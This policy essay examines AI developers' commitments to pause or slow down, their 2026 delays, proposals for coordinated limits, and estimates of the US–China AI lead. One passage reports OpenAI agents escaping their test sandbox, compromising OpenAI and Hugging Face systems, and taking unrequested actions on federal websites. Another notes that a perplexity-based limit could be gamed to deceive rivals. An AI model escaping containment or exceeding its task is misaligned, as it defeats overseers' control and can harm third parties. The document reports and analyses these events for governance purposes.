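Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, thinks making those specific commitments was a mistake. Mowshowitz points out that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made them.

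RogerDearnaley gave a numerical example of the competitive argument in a November comment on StanislavKrym's (2026) post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Suppose a careful developer thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Stopping alone would then lower the odds by 20 percentage points.

The calculation is right if stopping lets a rival get there first. But a developer with an eight-month lead can delay for three months and still get there first, and the delay might raise its 80%. The argument against stopping unilaterally is therefore much weaker for the leader, and Anthropic has retained a promise that covers that case.

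### What Anthropic promises when it is ahead

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers what the company will do once it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model. Anthropic's obligation to delay depends on its competitors. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version of the policy, 3.4, dated July 8, as current on December 2, 2026.

| Where competitors stand | What Anthropic commits to do |
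|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Delay development and release as needed, until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those at or near that level have contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| At least one is close and lacks strong safeguards | No commitment to delay |

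The third row follows from the other two, since neither commitment applies there. When the policy first changed, City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that pauses would no longer apply if the company believed it wasn't ahead. That is nearly right but omits the second row, where Anthropic would also delay if every close competitor was more careful than it was.

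The first row is a real rule for using a lead to slow down, which is unusual among published company policies. But Anthropic doesn't specify how many months make a lead "significant", how near "soon" is, or how it would compare its models with a rival's unreleased ones. Suppose two executives agree that the nearest competitor is five months behind. One considers any lead above three months significant, so the company could stop for two months. The other sets the threshold at six months and sees no obligation to stop. By Amodei's account, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the rule may almost never apply unless a few months counts as significant.

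The word "significant" also determines how much of its lead Anthropic would keep. The obligation lapses once the lead is no longer significant, so Anthropic would restart with a lead just below that threshold. Greenblatt and Larsen think a company in this position should use up most of whatever lead it has.

Uncertainty makes a delay less likely, because the first row requires clear evidence that no rival is close, and rivals keep their best models secret. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement. A company that can't tell whether its lead is two months or ten would probably lack the evidence that obliges it to stop.

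The policy also gives Anthropic a new incentive to underestimate its lead. GovAI explains that the old version rewarded the company for concluding that its models weren't yet dangerous. Under the current version, it can avoid a delay by concluding that its rivals are close. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision, so they would judge the size of the company's lead themselves.

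### What counts as "highly capable"

A model is highly capable when it meets Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has sped up dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research.

The second test is met only if progress runs at double the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and double the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. If better algorithms and more computing power normally improve AI ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean a ninefold improvement every six months, or about 81-fold in a year.

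Anthropic narrowed this test twice in 2026. In April it clarified that doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough, since twice the research effort may not produce twice the progress. In July it added that AI could be greatly speeding up research without meeting the test, if other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall pace normal. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace suggests that this hasn't begun. But the July revision means that AI systems could be doing a large share of Anthropic's research before its promise to delay takes effect.

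Before that point, and in the situation described in the third row of the table, Anthropic still has some duties. It publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it decides to go ahead with a dangerous model partly because rivals are creating the same danger, it must explain how its models compare with theirs. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. Outside reviewers must also examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut important material from the public version.

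Anthropic may also pause when the policy doesn't require it to, and writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so, though outsiders can't check whether it keeps that promise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans a separate policy framework on how fast AI development should go, which may set more definite terms.

### When a rival's safeguards are weaker

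OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also tied their safeguards to competitors, though without reference to a lead. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could relax its safeguards if another developer released a system with the same dangerous capability and weaker protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, and judge that relaxing them didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would still have to be stronger than the other developer's.

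The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is looser. The company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

These clauses could let even a company far ahead weaken its safeguards. If a developer ten months behind OpenAI released a hacking model without protections, OpenAI could cite that model to justify weaker protections on its own. Under Anthropic's rule, by contrast, a ten-month lead would probably count as significant, so Anthropic would have to delay once its own model was highly capable.

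### What the companies held back in 2026

A company that holds back a release loses sales, but it gives up some of its lead only if it also slows its development of more capable models. Both kinds of delay happened in 2026, and news reports sometimes confused them.

| When | What the company did | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | Release |
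| July and August | OpenAI paused training and slowed work on its Astra model | Building |
| Late September | OpenAI paused training of its latest models | Building |
| Late September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Release |
| Autumn | Anthropic postponed some launches and limited employees' use of one model | Release and internal use |
| November to January | Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | Building |

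Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was much better at hacking than its predecessors. Those organisations could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. On June 9 Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction had given defenders a head start of about two months, but had not required Anthropic to slow its research. Some sceptics called the warnings about Mythos a marketing ploy, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima.

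OpenAI went further, halting development in July after its agents' attack on Hugging Face became public, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. During a test of hacking ability, the agents had broken out of the environment meant to isolate them. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards so that testers could see everything they were able to do.

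A second reason came in August, before Astra was finished. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reports that OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model would reach the Critical level for hacking, and that it paused some work and slowed the model's development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, gives the attack and the early evidence about Astra as the reasons for changing pace. The company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The safety work included better security for its research environments and closer monitoring of models' written reasoning.

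On September 1 OpenAI confirmed its suspicion that Astra had reached the Critical level, the highest in its framework. *Path to Astra* describes the model, the first the company had placed at that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had slowed down when it only suspected that Astra was Critical. Once it had confirmed this, it strengthened its safeguards and continued towards release. The Critical level therefore requires better protection, which the company can put in place while development goes on.

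At the end of September OpenAI stopped training again as it reviewed several incidents in which its agents, while searching federal websites, had done things nobody asked for. In one case they found developers' access keys to Department of Education data. In another they took information that the Securities and Exchange Commission had published and posted it elsewhere on the internet. No nonpublic information appeared to have been disclosed, so OpenAI stopped on fairly mild evidence. Condon reports that OpenAI would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again in future. The company didn't set a date for resuming or a measure of confidence.

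Around the same time, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on September 28. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic's autumn delays affected both training and release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release. But in the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the six-week delay was to pretraining, from November to January. Anthropic separately postponed launches after finding that its classifiers, the filters that detect attempts at misuse, weren't yet good enough for more capable models. It had also kept one model from full internal use while it continued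 testing and strengthened its monitoring. This sets a company back more than a delayed launch does, because its researchers can't use the model to speed up their own work.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much lead a training delay uses up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be spending its computing power on the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause after such a public announcement. That gives some protection against an outright lie, but less against a pause that coincides with an existing gap in the schedule. More usefully, Amodei told Johnson's readers through his essay that the delay could run longer if safety and security progress was unsatisfactory by January. The delay therefore has a condition as well as a date, although only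 Anthropic can judge whether the condition holds.

None of the companies gave the size of a lead as its reason for stopping. OpenAI paused in response to incidents and a capability threshold. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's training delay followed no incident and that the company had decided to hold itself to a higher standard. He didn't say that it had built a highly capable model or had a significant lead, the two conditions that would have obliged it to delay. OpenAI's pauses suggest that a company can stop without being in the lead, since Karpf judged in September that Anthropic was winning. But the pauses were short enough for OpenAI to release two versions of Astra in the same year.

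### Stopping at the same time

In June 2026 both companies considered how developers might slow down together. In *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, Anthropic wrote that "it would be good for the world to have the option" to slow AI development or pause it temporarily (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic's research institute would study how to make a slowdown credible.

Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* describes the proposal as a global coordination mechanism. All the leading developers would have to take part, and each would need a credible way to show that it had slowed. Anthropic offered arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, but a training run leaves inspectors much less to see than missiles, which they could count.

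A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules. The two positions are fairly close, because companies would probably need a government to enforce an agreement, especially one that included Chinese developers. By the autumn OpenAI favoured combining collective action by the leading developers with government measures to change incentives and help with monitoring.

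A shared pause preserves the gap between developers, as a workable treaty would, so a company could agree to stop however small its lead, or with no lead at all. It would need to know that the others had stopped, which is why Anthropic makes verification its condition for pausing.

That arrangement suits the leader better than the follower. A Chinese developer eight months behind would be agreeing to stay eight months behind for as long as the pause lasted. It might accept because it feared the same disaster, but it would give up the chance to catch up while only the leader paused. *AI 2040* addresses this by letting the follower catch up. Anthropic gave few specifics, and Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think the company was making "a genuine call to slow down". He thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

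Amodei's essay of November 30 partly answers that doubt, because he asks for a law that would bind his own company. He says the law should contain five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit to keep AI from entirely taking over its own improvement, and the power to control the pace of frontier AI development.

He sees two ways to pace AI development. The government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could block the training and deployment of new models until the matching safeguards existed. He prefers the second because a company that wanted to move faster would have to make its technology safer first. A federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause was necessary.

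A law of this kind would reduce the nation's lead instead of one company's, and only foreign developers would gain. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei responds that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways of holding China back. Mowshowitz agrees. But like the earlier essays, this answer doesn't specify how many months of the lead the law could use up before precautions stopped being reasonable.

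Amodei sees the American lead in AI as what makes slowing down possible, but President Trump thinks slowing down would endanger that lead. In September Trump agreed with President Xi to share information on AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes". He said critics wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot", and he meant to keep it that way.

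Amodei also thinks a lead can be useful without a pause. He believes that when a leading company adopts a safety practice, others copy it to compete for staff and customers, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He writes that this works better when the company is in front, but that being in front also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is then racing towards superintelligence to set an example, which encourages others to race too. Amodei accepts that the example has some effect even from second place, so Anthropic could give up part of its lead and keep much of its influence.

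### An agreed limit on capability

OpenAI made its most specific proposal in late November. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers should limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to put safeguards in place before each step up in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

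A fixed limit would affect leads quite differently from a shared pause, because developers reach the limit at different times. The leader arrives first and has to wait there while it works on safeguards, and its rivals keep moving until they reach the same point. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and every developer can pass the limit as soon as it has shown that its own safeguards are adequate. If that takes the leader five months, it moves on with a three-month lead. If it takes ten, the follower reaches the limit while the leader is still there, and whichever finishes its safety work first goes ahead.

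| Who stops | What happens to the leader's advantage | What the plan depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company alone | Shrinks against every rival | A long enough lead over the nearest company |
| All American developers, by law | Stays the same at home and shrinks against China | A long enough national lead |
| All leading developers at once | Stays the same | Proof that the others have stopped |
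| Each developer on reaching an agreed limit | Shrinks while the leader waits | A measure of capability that everyone accepts |

So the leader does use up its lead under OpenAI's proposal, but doing so is less risky for it because a rival that catches up has to stop at the same limit and can't use the delay to build something more dangerous. This resembles the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, except that the follower has to respect the threshold too. A follower should also find the proposal easier to accept than a freeze, because it can keep catching up.

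This requires a way to tell when a model has reached the limit. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is the geometric mean of one divided by the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. If a model gave two successive words probabilities of one half and one eighth, its perplexity would be the geometric mean of 2 and 8, which is 4. Better models have lower scores, so a limit would be a score that no developer could go below without first showing adequate safeguards.

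The measure is practical because it gives a single number, and testers can calculate it without choosing a set of tasks that may soon become too easy. It also works for unreleased models if developers let someone test them.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and that developers could easily game it. He also expected it to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. That can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting text. A developer waiting at the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable without changing its score, and rivals relying on that score would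 believe it had stopped.

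## How far ahead the United States is

In late 2026 the best American AI models were probably three to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The range is wide because researchers measure the lead in several ways, and some results fall outside it. On one popular index the lead was about five weeks in July, and by some accounts the American lead in computing power is several years.

### How many months behind on tests

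Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure how far China lags on a given day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and finds the last date when the best American model scored no higher. Scores within one point count as equal. The lag is the time since that date. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, it averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

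In mid-December 2025, for example, no Chinese model had yet matched OpenAI's o3, which came out that April, so the lag was eight months and kept growing until a better Chinese model appeared. Estimates of the lag therefore tend to be low just after a big Chinese release and high just before one.

Another method is to divide the gap in points by the speed of progress. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 and the best Chinese models about 145. Epoch AI found that frontier scores had been rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in late 2024. At that speed, the gap equaled about seven and a half months of progress, close to the eight months from the first method.

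The two methods agree less well for 2026. Epoch AI found that from January to about May, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and eight points. At 14 points a year, eight points would be almost seven months. The frontier may have sped up, since eight points in four months is 24 points a year. 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), reports an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If so, a lead measured in months can shrink while the difference in ability stays the same.

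The four-month figure compares open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States. Epoch AI considers the two gaps similar because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. That may be changing, as Anthropic reports that Chinese developers seem to be keeping their best models private.

The estimated lag also depends on which American model a Chinese model is compared with. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that two models rarely have exactly the same score. Matching the Chinese model to the American model that scores just above it understates the lag, and matching it to the one just below overstates it. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trend lines to both countries' models and compare those.

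The American lead over China can look short. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored 57 on the Intelligence Index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026). Only Claude Fable 5, with 60, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with 59, scored higher. Fable 5 was the first model to score above 56, and it took first place on June 9, about five weeks before K3's release. The lag would be longer if K3 were compared with Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that scored 56.

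### What government testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a government body that tests AI models. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) concluded that the best Chinese model it had tested was about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI treats models like students and test questions like exam questions. It gives each model *i* an ability *θᵢ* and each question *j* a difficulty *δⱼ*, and assumes that the model's chance of answering correctly is

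*pᵢⱼ* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*)).

CAISI then estimates the model abilities and question difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. Estimating difficulty lets it compare models that didn't all answer the same questions. On CAISI's published scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so on a task that DeepSeek had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

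DeepSeek's own tests put V4 level with American models that were about two months old, while CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had chosen its tests before seeing the results, and two of them used questions that weren't public, so developers couldn't easily have trained their models on the answers. On those two, V4 scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% at translating software into other programming languages, and 46% against 79% on abstract puzzles. But on three mathematics tests it was within three points of GPT-5.5.

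The choice of tests affects the estimated lag much more than statistical error does. CAISI gives an error margin of 28 points for V4. American models gained roughly 460 points in the eight or nine months after GPT-5, so that margin equals about two weeks of progress. Switching from CAISI's tests to DeepSeek's changes the estimated lag by six months.

CAISI's choices are also open to question. It gives equal weight to five subjects, so a single hacking test counts for as much as all three mathematics tests together. V4 scored only 32% on the hacking test, and CAISI estimated that score from a subset of attempts. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, says CAISI is part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI. Even so, CAISI's evaluation is better evidence than results on tests that the developer chose.

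CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3 together in July, but only on hacking. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well below the newest American models but didn't convert the results into a lead in months. In 41 tasks that asked models to turn known software flaws into attacks, K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so six and seven times.

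Other hacking tests show a smaller gap. Britain's AISI found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's tests mainly used narrow tasks, and the gap was somewhat longer in simulated attacks with many steps. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in the joint tests, so a model can be only months behind on small tasks and still fail at the hardest part of a real attack.

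### Test scores and practical use

Many news stories give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, and called that a record low (ChinaTechNews.com, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). The two organisations must be measuring different things, because 6% can't be a record low two months after 2.7%. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave about 3% in October and also called it the lowest on record.

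These percentages don't convert directly into months. When the best models get nearly everything right, a model can trail them by only a few points and still be much worse at the hardest work. On one of CAISI's science tests, GPT-5.5 scored 96% and DeepSeek V4 scored 90%, which means DeepSeek made two and a half times as many mistakes.

The measured American lead grew in autumn 2026, when Artificial Analysis made its index harder. On October 26, Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was fourth on the index, three points behind the best American model, according to 박 (2026), in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*. Artificial Analysis then revised the index to include real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more non-public questions. By early December, 祁 reports, Kimi K3.1 Pro had fallen to twelfth place with 47 points, while Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65.

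The gap grew from 3 points to 18 partly because of the new tests and partly because American companies had released better models in November. 祁 thinks the new index is fairer, because people increasingly use AI for long and difficult tasks instead of asking it questions. The 18 points can't be converted into years using Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, because the two organisations use different scales.

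The United States has no lead on some tasks. GLM-5.2 reached first place in a ranking for agentic coding, in which a model programs by itself. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. A government worried about AI taking over AI research might care a lot about agentic coding but would care little about websites.

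### Models that companies haven't released

Public rankings leave out models that companies haven't released to the public. The risk analysis company RANE (2026) notes that the rankings placing Kimi K3 near the top excluded Anthropic's Mythos, which wasn't publicly available.

*It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, an online post from the spring, estimates the gap at about six months after allowing for the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Judging only by public models, the author thought Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was less than two months behind. But Anthropic already had Mythos internally in February, and the author guessed that Moonshot had released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it.

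The real lead is longer than the public one if American companies hold models back longer than Chinese companies do. If American developers wait four months before releasing a model and Chinese developers wait two weeks, the real lead is about three and a half months longer. Outsiders can't easily check either delay. American delays grew in 2026 as OpenAI and Anthropic postponed releases for safety reasons, so public rankings may now understate the lead by more than before. Chinese companies could also start holding back their best models.

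### How distillation hides part of the lead

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress relied on abilities extracted from American models. Chhabra puts the American lead at 18 months without distillation and six to nine months with it, which suggests that this copying hides at least half of the lead.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did so well on general tests and so badly at the hardest hacking tasks. A model can learn to imitate good answers without acquiring all the skill that produced them. But 祁 points out that the Chinese companies haven't confirmed all the details of Anthropic's accusations, and that nobody outside them can say how much distillation contributed to each model. DeepSeek also made original advances in efficiency.

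The 18-month figure is mainly useful for judging what would happen if American companies stopped the copying. 祁 reports that Anthropic found a larger campaign in September and took new technical measures against it. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and the crackdown on distillation.

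### Computing power

The American advantage in chips is far larger than the advantage in models. Anthropic puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, citing an analysis of the two companies' roadmaps by analysts it doesn't name. Output here means total processing performance, which is roughly how much calculation all the chips made in a year can do.

These are forecasts based on product plans, and they compare only two companies. Google and Amazon also make AI chips, and counting them would increase the American advantage. Chinese developers use smuggled chips and rent American ones abroad, which reduces it. The percentages cover only new chips, but developers can keep using chips they bought earlier.

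Anthropic attributes its other figure, an elevenfold American advantage under tighter controls, to "one study", which it also doesn't name. This ratio is lower than 25 to one, probably because it covers all the computing power that China's AI companies could use, whoever made the chips. It describes what might follow from a change in policy, not the present gap.

Officials can't assume that an elevenfold advantage in computing power gives the United States a similar lead in AI models. By Daniel Kokotajlo's rough estimate, ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast. If American developers worked three times as fast as Chinese ones, the US lead would grow by eight months each year. Epoch AI's figures show no such growth between 2023 and 2025. The advantage in computing power may have been smaller than elevenfold, or Chinese developers may have made up for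 it with distillation, published research and more efficient methods.

### What insiders think, and how the lead has changed

People at AI companies know about some unreleased models, which public tests don't cover. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis estimated that China was six months behind. In May Anthropic wrote that American systems were "at least several months ahead", which could mean five months or 15, and called such estimates "necessarily uncertain". Chhabra estimated six to nine months. In August Kokotajlo, who no longer works at an AI company, estimated about six months.

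Insiders know their own company's models much better than China's, and they aren't neutral. Anthropic uses the size of the lead to argue for stricter export controls. It can make that case by saying the lead is small and in danger or large enough to be worth protecting, so it's hard to tell which way its interests would bias the estimate.

Kimi K3 lowered many people's estimates. Before its release, Axios reports, American policymakers took comfort from estimates of six to 12 months. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought the gap had fallen from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the usual view of six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

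The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, estimated the American lead at three to 12 months in a 2026 report, which 虎嗅网 published in Chinese in September as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The report compared older models, such as Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2, so it doesn't reflect Kimi K3 or the American releases of November.

The table lists older estimates by the period each describes. The estimates use different methods, so not all differences between rows reflect real changes in the lead.

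| Time | Estimated lead | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 14 months | First Chinese model to pass GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index |
| End of 2024 | 18 months | Anthropic's estimate to Congress |
| January 2025 | 6 months | Anthropic's estimate after DeepSeek's R1 |
| January 2025 | 7–10 months | Amodei's estimate for DeepSeek's models |
| Most of 2025 | 6–10 months | Open and closed models on British hacking tests |
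| December 2025 | 8 months | Best public models on Epoch AI's index |
| January 2026 | 6 months | Hassabis's judgement |
| January–May 2026 | 4 months | Open and closed models on Epoch AI's index |
| May 2026 | 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's tests |
| July 2026 | 3–5 months | Lambert's judgement after Kimi K3 |

The lead was clearly longer in the spring of 2024 than it has usually been since, but the trend after that is harder to see. The British hacking tests are the best evidence that the gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, because they compare similar models in the same way at both times. The revised Artificial Analysis index suggests that the gap had widened again by December, but there is no figure in months to show whether it returned to its 2025 level.

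### The lead and the thresholds

Four lead sizes matter most in the proposals. Aschenbrenner thought a two-month lead left no margin for safety. Greenblatt expects a single leading company to have at most nine months for safety work. Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Anthropic all use a range of one year to two years.

| Measure | Estimate | Two months | Nine months | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
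| Public models on the Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | About 5 weeks | No | No | No | No |
| Open and closed models on Epoch AI's index, early 2026 | 4 months | Yes | No | No | No |
| Public models on CAISI's tests, May 2026 | 8 months | Yes | No | No | No |
| Insiders' judgements, 2026 | 6–9 months | Yes | Only at the top | No | No |
| Ahmed's possible lag, November 2026 | Up to 9 months | Probably | Only at the top | No | No |
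| CNAS's range, 2026 | 3–12 months | Yes | Near the top | Only at the top | No |
| Chhabra's estimate without distillation | 18 months | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parrack's estimate for computing power | Several years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

The lead over China is very likely more than two months, since the only lower result comes from a public index soon after a major Chinese release. It is probably less than a year, because neither of the two results that clearly exceed a year shows how long a Chinese developer would need to match the best American model. One assumes no distillation, and the other measures the lead in chips.

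The nine-month threshold is further away than the table suggests, because it requires one company to be ahead of all its competitors, including other American ones. On the December version of the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was 18 points ahead of the best Chinese model but only three ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Anthropic therefore wouldn't be nine months ahead of OpenAI even if the United States were nine months ahead of China.

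## How much lead a slowdown uses up

If a country is *L* months ahead, wants to keep a lead of *R* months, and has a rival that continues at full speed, it can stop completely for at most *L* − *R* months. A stop of *P* months therefore requires a lead of at least *P* + *R* months. A country that wanted to stop for six months and still be three months ahead would need a nine-month lead, which is about the most the United States probably had over China in late 2026.

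A leader that slows to a fraction *v* of full speed for *T* months loses *T*(1 − *v*) months of lead. The same amount of lead therefore allows either a short stop or a longer slowdown, and which is better depends on the safety work. Researchers who need the model they are studying to stay unchanged would prefer the stop, while those waiting for slow experiments to finish would prefer the longer slowdown.

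A government that is unsure of its lead would have to subtract its margin of error too.

### Why testing needs almost no lead

Testing and reporting rules use up far less of a lead than a pause would. In his 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander considers the most discussed AI safety bills at the time, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Under these bills, the largest developers would have to publish safety policies, avoid retaliating against whistleblowers, and check whether their models could hack critical infrastructure or help make biological weapons.

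Alexander estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumes a large company would spend $25 million on the same work. Training a model like GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion or more, so the tests would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that staff, delay and complexity would bring the total closer to 1%. He expects the next round of demands, for outside audits and chips that reveal their location, to add perhaps another 1%.

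Alexander puts the American advantage in computing power at about tenfold and thinks it is worth one to two years. A 2% rise in training costs would reduce the advantage to about 9.8-fold. If every tenfold difference is worth 12 to 24 months, the lead lost is

(12 to 24 months) × log₁₀(10 / 9.8),

or three to six days. Anthropic's six-week training delay was several times longer.

Heavier rules could use up a serious amount of lead. Alexander considers what would happen if there were ten rules and each added 10% to the cost of training instead of 1%. On the same scale, one such rule would use up two to four weeks of lead, and all ten would double the cost of training and use up about four to seven months. These estimates are probably too high, because the American advantage in computing power has produced a smaller lead in models than Alexander's scale implies.

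Decisions about chips matter much more. Alexander cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that selling advanced chips to China would cut the American advantage to about twofold. A fall from tenfold to twofold would shorten the lead by eight to 17 months on his scale. He also thinks some safety rules could lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect their models from theft, and location checks on chips would make smuggling harder.

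So a government can't reasonably cite too small a lead as a reason not to require testing. But the rules in Alexander's estimate don't require a developer to stop when a test goes badly, and stopping is what uses up months of the lead.

### A rival that copies the leader

Subtracting the length of a slowdown from the lead gives the remaining lead only if the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. Alexander writes that most advances in one country quickly spread to the other, or the other steals them. He describes China's strategy as "fast follow", in which it hopes to use smuggled chips and stolen technology to stay one or two years behind instead of four or five.

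A rival that relies on the leader's work slows down when the leader does. Let *d* be the share of the rival's progress that comes from copying the leader's latest advances. If copying ended as soon as the leader stopped, a pause of *P* months would use up only (1 − *d*)*P* months of lead. If *d* were one half, a six-month pause would use up three months, and the leader would need a lead of six months instead of nine to have three months left afterwards. Smuggled chips don't count towards *d*, since they keep working while the leader is paused.

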